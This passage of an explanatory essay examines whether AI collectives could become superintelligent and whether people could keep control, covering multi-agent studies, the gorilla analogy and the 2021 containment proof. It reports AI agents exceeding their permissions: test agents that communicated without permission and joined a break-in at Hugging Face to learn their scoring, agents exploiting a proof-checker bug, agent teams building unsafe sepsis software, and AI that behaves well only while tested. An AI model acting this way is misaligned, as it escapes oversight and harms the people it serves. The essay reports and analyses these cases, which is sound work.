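Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to replace each AI instance running today with more instances than there are people. Small changes in the annual rates make a large difference over a decade. If spending on hardware stopped growing and the other factors gave a fourfold increase a year, effective compute would grow about a millionfold instead. The number of copies could also grow more slowly than effective compute, because more capable models may need more compute per copy.

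The study describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Developers go on enlarging models, data and computing power. Nobody knows how much ability each increase will buy.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace or greatly extend today's approach, which trains large neural networks mostly on human data. Breakthroughs of this kind are almost impossible to forecast.
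- **Collectives.** Many AGIs form something like an automated corporation or a market. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI improves its successors' code and chips, produces data and tools that later systems can reuse, or divides labour so efficiently that it frees resources for further growth.

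Only the collective pathway relies directly on copies. Genewein and colleagues argue that if single systems stalled near the human level while computing power kept growing, developers could still run millions of them and perhaps get a superhuman organisation with no superhuman members. They leave open whether a group of identical models gains much from working together. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things, but copies start with only the first advantage.

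Seven frictions could slow or stop progress. The study pairs each with developments that might offset it.

| Friction | How it could slow AI | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human-made data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Method | Neural networks of today's kind fall short of AGI | Extensions of the method, or a new one |
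| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts fails to form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead governments to cap progress | Commercial and military rivalry |

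Copying is most directly relevant to the growing difficulty of research. The study cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, because adding researchers does not make a chemical reaction run faster.

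Copies might help less with abstraction. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity. If they are right, a million copies might all lack the same concepts, though they suggest that a large collective could still go far beyond AGI in other ways.

The study doesn't predict which frictions will matter most. It concludes that nobody can rule out further acceleration, and that AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single one when it reaches human level. This supports the expectation that AI will go far beyond the human level, but gives little support to the idea of a single distinct threshold.

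### When more copies add little

Copies of one AI tend to share their mistakes, so a million of them are not a million independent advisers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. For a million copies with a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999,999 × 0.1, or about 100,000, so the copies count as about ten independent opinions. Adding another billion copies would hardly change this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

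Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the variety of answers in teams of up to 30 language models. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies that read and discussed each other's answers produced about as much variety as a single model. On arithmetic word problems, they produced as much as about 1.8 models, compared with about 6 when each copy only reconsidered its own answer. Discussion made the copies agree more, which removed much of their initial variety. Mixing models from three developers helped, but changing how the copies communicated did not. Most of the models were small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may behave differently.

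The ceiling applies to opinions, but not to all work. Copies that write different parts of a program don't need to disagree with each other. The ceiling also matters less when somebody can check an answer, as with a proof, because one success is enough. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of working, a million independent attempts should succeed about a hundred times. But if every copy lacks the same necessary idea, all million attempts fail.

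Copies can also get in each other's way because they are similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job and chose between two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, when one server could complete six and the other two. Every agent had just seen the same evidence that the larger server was working again. When the agents used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and were given a description of how the server could recover, all nine chose it in each of 24 runs. Six jobs finished and the smaller server stood idle, although an agent that chose it would have been certain to finish its job.

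In two other models, agents spread out more when the researchers gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for. People seem to vary without such help. In a related experiment, reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of 240 people averaged travel times under an hour, while no AI agent did.

Work that must happen in sequence sets a different limit, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a fraction s of a job cannot be split, N workers can speed it up by at most

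1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose that 5 per cent of a job cannot be split. A hundred copies finish it about 17 times faster than one copy, and a million copies finish it just under 20 times faster. Adding more copies cannot raise the speedup above 20 times, because the indivisible 5 per cent takes as long as it did with one copy.

A million copies working at human speed would not meet DeepMind's bar on such a job, because a group of 20,000 human experts would already be close to the twentyfold limit and the copies would finish barely any sooner. To take a tenth of the time, the copies would have to think about ten times faster or find a method with fewer steps. Faster thinking is plausible for software, but it doesn't shorten a clinical trial. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a collective is, unless the work divides easily.

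### What teams of AI agents do in practice

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same total computing power, so a team could outperform a single agent only by using that power better. Teams with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where members can study different parts of a question separately. On a game-planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

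Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could already solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. Agents that worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, while a coordinator that checked their work kept this to about fourfold. These are only tendencies, because the statistical model behind them explained just 37 per cent of the variation in results.

Much larger teams can still achieve more when time is short and money is plentiful. In *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research study, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild complex programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. Without a central manager, the agents claimed pieces of work, shared findings and merged their code. On the five hardest tasks in a public benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 per cent with 8, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per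 cent with 128.

For one program, the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents. The share of tests passed rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 per cent with 128 and 55.1 per cent with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points. All the agents ran the same model with the same instructions, apart from an identifying number, but some came to specialise in merging other agents' code and others in particular technical areas. A uniform group can evidently develop some division of labour.

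Smaller studies have found that the returns from adding agents can fall early. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), software teams used the least text per agent at about eight members, and coordination took up more of their effort beyond that size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as teams of copies of one model grew, while the amount of text they processed increased with the square of the number of agents. Microsoft's results suggest that better ways of organising agents may move these limits.

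A team can also be less safe than its members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude models with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

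With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to what a large collective of its copies will do.

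Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. Team members tested the whole program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for news articles. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

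Agents that serve different users have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team with one agent per user. When users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. Many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

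Some fixes were easy. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents meet by chance, nobody may be able to provide a leader or common rules. This is a problem for LeCun's hope that people's AI assistants will protect them from a hostile AI, because millions of assistants with different owners might coordinate worse than millions of copies with one goal.

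### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a large scale without being asked. While OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on a message board without permission, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

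The incident weakens the reassuring interpretation of the team experiments, that large groups of agents are too disorganised to be dangerous. These agents shared an interest in their scores and found a way to pursue it together. The incident is still far from Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs across the world act together against people until they win.

Genewein and colleagues think that such incidents are probably not isolated. When agents have plenty of computing power and an automatic scoring system, and ordinary approaches fail, they start to explore behaviour that the scoring system cannot detect. The study also describes a simulated mathematics conference run by Paglieri and co-authors, in which one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and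 finally staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats, and Paglieri and co-authors think they could have contained the cheating if they had. So a large group of agents will not necessarily act as a bloc, and people may be able to use some of its members to watch the others.

### Better equipment or a new kind of mind?

One objection is that speed and copies, even in these numbers, would give an AI better equipment but not make it superintelligent. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The same doubt applies to copies, since a million dogs would not do much better than one dog with a thousand years.

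The comparison is fair to systems that lack some ability altogether, since copying multiplies a system's existing abilities without adding new ones. It is less fair to the argument from copying, which starts with an AI that already outperforms the best person in virtually every field. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would amount to superintelligence.

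The physicist David Deutsch gives a more hopeful version of the objection. He argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with computers. If so, no AI would have thoughts that people could never understand. But overseers would also have to understand those thoughts in time to keep control. A million copies running at 50 times human speed would do about a million years' worth of human thinking every week. Human overseers might be able to understand any page of it and still never read more than a tiny fraction. They would have to rely on other AI systems to read the rest and report honestly.

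For control, then, it makes little difference whether a collective is a new kind of mind or a very large number of familiar ones, but it matters more for the idea of a distinct threshold. A new kind of mind might appear suddenly, whereas the number and speed of copies rise gradually as more chips are supplied, and there is no particular number or speed at which people should clearly start to worry.

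## Humans and chimpanzees: does greater intelligence bring control?

People who argue that an AI more able than every organisation on Earth would be uncontrollable still need to explain why the more able side would end up in charge. They most often answer that this has already happened between humans and the other apes.

### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas survive. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Stuart Russell's statement that the species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the danger that people could end up in the same position with machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they will then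 have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, asked on BBC radio in December 2024 how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He knew of very few, Macao News (2024) reported, and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at up to 20 per cent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes a similar remark by Hinton and argues that AI may disempower people the way people disempowered tigers and gorillas.

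In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI imagine dodos making films about the human invasion of Mauritius. The humans in the films have guns, but their big brains fill them with existential angst, and the dodos peck them to death while they stand frozen. Dodos might enjoy this story, but the real humans' advantages came with no such flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect a superintelligence to have some fatal flaw are making up the same kind of story.

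Yudkowsky has also used chimpanzees to argue that a modest difference between minds can have enormous effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of cells, but only humans have been to the Moon. MIRI argues that the gap between AI and people could be wider. The human birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These facts make a large gap in ability plausible, but they don't show what its effects would be.

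### The unstated premise

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the analogy out as a series of premises and lists objections to them. With its missing link filled in, the argument runs:

1. People control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent.
2. AI will be more intelligent than people.
3. Whatever gave people power over chimpanzees would give AI power over people.
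4. AI will therefore control the fate of people.

Writers usually leave the third premise unstated. It holds only if AI would have more of whatever made the difference between people and apes, and if people have no offsetting advantage that apes lacked.

The first premise fits most of the animal kingdom badly. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any sense. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives this second example and finds the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Only humans have gained this kind of power over other species, so the argument rests on a single case, and humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides intelligence.

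A supporter can reply that intelligence brings control only above some level, or only if it includes certain skills. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on which skills those are. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet this has not given them control over us. Russell uses the example against the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. The example shows that one side can dominate another without being ahead in everything. It also means that an AI could be better than people at many things, as a calculator is at arithmetic, and still not dominate them.

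### Brains or accumulated knowledge?

In 1854 an American naval expedition under Isaac Strain got lost in Panama's Darien jungle. The men had arrived with ample supplies and were motivated and cooperative, but they could not master the basics of finding food there. Henrich (2023), an anthropologist who has collected such cases, concludes that people would lose a survival contest in Darien to small-brained monkeys, even if the monkeys were also new to the place. Strain's men lacked local knowledge. Nobody works out alone how to remove the poison from a root or make a good bow, so people rely on knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

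Henrich argues that, over hundreds of thousands of years or more, humans have come to rely entirely on accumulated knowledge. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes him as attributing our success to a unique ability to learn from others, "not to our raw brainpower". Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* describes a similar view as an emerging consensus, and adds that culture gave people their large brains and intelligence, not the other way round.

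In the best-known experiment on the question, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two plates held more. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of these right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. The other six were social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had demonstrated. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and the apes 33 to 36 per cent. The children outperformed the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, which is evidence against the idea that people are simply more intelligent all round.

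Later work complicates this result. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that members of their own species had tested the children but not the apes. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that two-year-old children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By the age of four, the children had added an advantage on these tasks to their earlier social one, while the apes had hardly improved. Nobody knows how much of the children's later gain comes from the brain and how much from two more years of being taught. A review, *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), found that some great apes match children of about three and a half on certain symbolic tasks, but that apes have not shown the symbol systems that may set human intelligence apart.

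Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested more directly whether a group can build on its members' discoveries. They gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, and the researchers saw none of this in the chimpanzees.

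Human brains have not grown in the past 12,000 years, but the population has risen from a few million to about eight billion, and people have gone from stone tools to satellites. Chimpanzees were in much less danger from people 12,000 years ago, even though those people had brains like ours. However, hunters with stone weapons probably helped to wipe out many large animals well before farming began, so people with such brains can be deadly even with a small stock of shared knowledge.

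The two explanations are compatible, since a species as unintelligent as ants could not reach the Moon even with culture. But the cultural explanation changes what the analogy supports. Once a group passes on more knowledge than it loses, its knowledge can keep growing. Our ancestors reached that point, while the ancestors of chimpanzees did not. This may have been a distinct threshold, but an AI more intelligent than people would not cross it again, because people already have. A better comparison might be between two human societies that both accumulate knowledge, one much faster than the other. That comparison is hardly reassuring, since societies with better weapons and organisation have often conquered others, but the weaker ones have sometimes held out, made treaties or caught up.

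### AI inherits the library

One weakness of the cultural objection is that AI also learns from humanity's accumulated knowledge. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. AI may also add to that knowledge faster than people do, because copies can share what they learn in ways that people cannot.

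Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, makes a strong case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that humans owe much of their power to culture. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many people over many generations, and hardly at all from his own. An AI as clever as one human would be no better off than Alice if it had only its own intelligence. But Grace's best guess is that AI will easily be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave it in a stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

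The part of Grace's argument that holds up is about scale. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. An AI twice as clever as any person would make a somewhat larger contribution to the technology everyone uses, not get technology twice as good. It would have to work on the scale of a society to match what a society achieves.

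This is a good objection to the idea that the first individually superhuman AI could quickly take over the world, but a weaker one to the idea that a large collective of them could. Grace also allows an exception for problems where only the best mind matters. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten overtakes the best individual and all of humanity at once. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this exception covers some important work.

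Grace also expects AI systems to sell their work rather than hoard it, as most households do. Their discoveries would then add to society's shared knowledge, and any wages would go to the systems' owners. People could also refuse AI the right to own property, vote or hold office. An AI that depends on society for its power would therefore have only as much as people allowed it, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over early humans. However, a company may keep its best system's discoveries to itself, and AI systems may exchange knowledge that their owners don't see, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026.

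Grace points out that people have AI tools too, so the human level of performance keeps moving. An AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. An agent would still have some advantages, since it would know the final purpose of each step and would lose no time passing work between a person and a tool. Grace is unsure how much knowing the purpose matters, and thinks the time saved matters mainly in quick, minor tasks, since a person making one large financial decision has time to get out a calculator.

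Human partners have since added less than this suggests, both in chess and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. If people keep up by letting the tools decide, they rely on the tools' goals as well as their abilities. Tools therefore narrow the gap as long as people can tell good advice from bad.

Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages such as money, allies and trust. By Grace's figures, a person with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because differences between people may be tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligent AI. Grace replies that the human range can be wide. In chess, for example, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. But Mensa's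 members don't share a goal, and income is a poor measure of how much power someone could gain if they tried. Still, Grace is right that intelligence is not the same as power, a point Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also make in *AI as Normal Technology*. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that companies and countries are racing to build superhuman AI because they equate intelligence with power.

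Grace's last comparison is with corporations, which can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that differ from most people's and try to gain power. By the logic of the argument, they should have taken over, but people mostly keep them within bounds. Carlsmith argues that AI could be different because corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or go home for the day. A company made up entirely of AI systems would have none of these limits unless somebody built them in.

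### When the weaker side directs the stronger

In answer to Hinton's question, there seem to be more than a few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The weaker side has control if it can still stop or redirect the stronger side when the two want different things. If it gets its way only when the stronger side wants to help, the stronger side is caring for it rather than being controlled by it.

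Hinton's own example is a baby that controls its mother. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called this the only model we have of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, and proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. But a baby's cry affects what its mother does because she cares, and if she decided to leave, the baby could do nothing about it. Other adults might then step in to help the baby, but humanity would have no one else to help it.

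By this test, the baby is cared for but has no control. Hinton seems to accept this. According to a TechCentral.ie article that also calls the metaphor sexist, he wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. In the sense used here, people do not control a system they cannot fire, so his proposal is to give AI good goals and live with the loss of control. Hinton expects most caring AIs to keep the maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. But if developers got the instinct slightly wrong, nobody could correct it afterwards. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that alignment means reliable and reasonable compliance and has nothing to do with loving humanity.

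Voters sometimes control experts. In 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union although a large majority of economists expected leaving to damage the economy, and the government carried out the decision. The voters were in control whether or not they were right. But economists are not much more intelligent than other people, they disagree with each other, and they have no armed force of their own. Voters also depend on courts, officials and rival politicians, who are as capable as any expert, to enforce the result.

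The owners of a company can likewise dismiss a manager who understands the business far better than they do, but that power depends on other people's willingness to respect it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was set to be replaced. Owners also have trouble judging what managers tell them, which is why they pay auditors. Ajeya Cotra has imagined a much wider gap, in which an eight-year-old inherits a vast company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can test and interview the candidates, but an honest candidate and a clever fraud may both say what the child wants to hear. With trustworthy adults to help, the child could manage quite well. People supervising a superintelligence would need similarly trustworthy help, which might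 have to come from another AI.

Microbes are a different sort of counterexample, because the more intelligent side fails to control the less intelligent one. People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Microbes are hard to control because they are tiny and numerous and evolve quickly. But they don't direct human affairs either. People are large, breed slowly and need farmland, so they couldn't rely on being as hard for a superintelligence to remove as microbes are for people.

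A few parasites control hosts that have better brains. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but it makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into it, which gives the fungus a good place to release its spores. Hinton is therefore wrong that a mother and baby are the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In both cases, the weaker side has a specific way to influence the stronger side's behaviour, and evolution took a very long time to produce it. People will have to build a similar means of influencing AI deliberately and much faster if they are to have one.

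Other relationships between unequal species involve no control on either side. *What would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* discusses mutualism, in which each species provides something the other needs, and argues that more than one analogy may fit AI. These arrangements could let people survive, but they last only while they suit the stronger side, as the gorillas' case shows. The Virunga mountains had about 250 mountain gorillas in the early 1980s and now have more than twice as many, thanks to rangers, vets and tourists' money, but the gorillas had no say in their recovery.

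### Apes did not train humans

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference between the two cases is that people can control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers choose what a system learns from and test it before anyone else can use it. They can put it in thousands of invented situations, record everything it does, and change or delete it if they don't like the result. Chimpanzees with this kind of control over early humans would have been in a very different position.

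AI Impacts quotes Bostrom asking why chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that people are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats. But unlike the chimpanzees, people have an off switch and know they might need one, and they have this advantage before a superintelligence exists. Whether it is large enough depends on whether training gives a system the goals its developers intend.

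Evolution is a discouraging precedent because it selected people for having descendants over an immense number of generations, yet people invented contraception. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". They are not decisive, because evolution has no foresight, while developers can notice that a system is going wrong and change how they train it.

In written testimony to the US Senate, Russell (2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) argued that language models may pick up goals from the people they imitate. People write to persuade, sell or seduce, so a model that learns to write as they do may learn to pursue those goals too. He gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney and spent pages urging a married journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five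 prompts, which restored some control by restricting the system but did not correct its goals. Russell added that nobody could find out what goals such models have.

Evidence from 2026 indicates that training still doesn't reliably determine an AI system's goals. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July apparently did so because of an interest in their scores that their developers had not intended. The Claude model produced a much less safe sepsis program when it worked in a team than when it worked alone, despite having the same training. Both results show that good behaviour in situations developers have checked may not carry over to others, though neither shows a settled plan to take power. Research on using weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems has had some encouraging results, but none with a gap as wide as the one between people and a superintelligence.

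People can also find weaknesses in a system that outperforms them. Russell's testimony describes Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, which an average player could beat with an unusual but legal style. This is close to the fatal flaw that Yudkowsky and Soares ridicule in their story about the dodos. But researchers found the weakness by training another program to attack the Go program over a great many games, during which the Go program could not object, hide or learn from its defeats. Developers have that kind of access to their systems today. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would remove much of this advantage.

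## The 2021 proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Tests show only how an AI behaves in the tests. A better safeguard would be a procedure that determines, before anyone runs a program, whether it will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no such procedure can be right about every program. The Max Planck Society brought the result to a wide audience in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a considerably stronger claim than the one proved.

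### The halting problem

The proof rests on a much older result about whether programs finish. A program that counts to ten halts, and one that counts upwards forever does not. Many programs are harder to classify. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that breaks the rule. It halts only if the conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a version of this example and notes that no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. Running the program for longer could show that it halts, but never that it runs forever.

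In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can answer the question correctly for every program and every input. A modern version of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Write a second program, G, that takes the text of a program as its input. G uses H to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text.
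3. If H reports that it halts, G loops forever. If H reports that it doesn't, G stops at once.
4. Now run G on its own text. If H reports that G halts, G loops forever. If H reports that G loops forever, G stops.

H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. For one program and one input, the question is always decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases.

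### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They split containment into two parts. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D will harm people. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it will and allows it otherwise. Control is simple to write once Harm exists, so the proof is about Harm.

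It uses a program called HaltHarm, which has two lines:

execute T(I)
execute HarmHumans()

T can be any program and I any input for it. HarmHumans is an action that harms people and takes a finite time. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm runs HarmHumans only after T finishes, so it harms people if and only if T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether T halts, for any T and any I. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist either.

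The theorem is correct, but its core is not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces that core to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that every non-trivial question about what programs do is undecidable. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, which are easy to answer.

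The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. If the second line of HaltHarm deleted a file, the same argument would show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will delete a file. People still use ordinary software every day. Alfonseca and colleagues note that everyone is confident that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, even though nobody has proved it. They doubt that such confidence would extend to a superintelligence. That doubt may be a good reason to worry, but it is separate from the theorem.

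An obvious objection to the proof is that people need to judge one particular AI, not all programs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, that the world can supply any program as input, and that the machine can take at least one action that harms people. If all this is true of a single AI, determining its behaviour across all possible inputs is as hard as solving the halting problem.

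CSER replies that developers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think that solving problems such as epidemics and climate change requires a machine without that limit. Neither side proves its claim. But the ability to run any program isn't dangerous by itself. A web browser runs whatever program a page contains, and it is reasonably safe because it gives those programs no command for reading the rest of the disk. The proof depends on this too, because one of its assumptions is that T, which can be any program, is harmless while isolated. The danger arises when a harmful action depends on the result of an arbitrary computation.

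Complete isolation would also make an AI useless, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, so people would have to let some of its output through and judge it. Their definition of containment requires blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. A rule that blocks everything meets the first requirement. The theorem shows only that no procedure can meet both. It also doesn't apply to methods that don't depend on predicting harm, such as running the AI on inferior hardware, one of eight methods the paper lists from Bostrom's book.

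A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as later work on one of the paper's comparisons shows. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes as many symbols before halting as any machine with its number of internal states can. No general procedure can identify every busy beaver, and according to the paper, no one had yet managed to analyze about 40 five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that used methods suited to particular machines.

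### Could anyone tell that a superintelligence had arrived?

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide which programs display superintelligence, since some do and others don't. As a result, they write, "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

By the same reasoning, no general procedure can decide whether a program plays good chess. People still rank chess programs reliably by playing them against each other with a clock. Rice's theorem is about what a program would do with unlimited time, whereas a test with a time limit always ends. Running a system for a week shows whether it can solve fifty given problems in that time. The corollary is therefore a weak obstacle to detecting a threshold. The practical obstacles are greater, since nobody could run Google DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts,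 and a system may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

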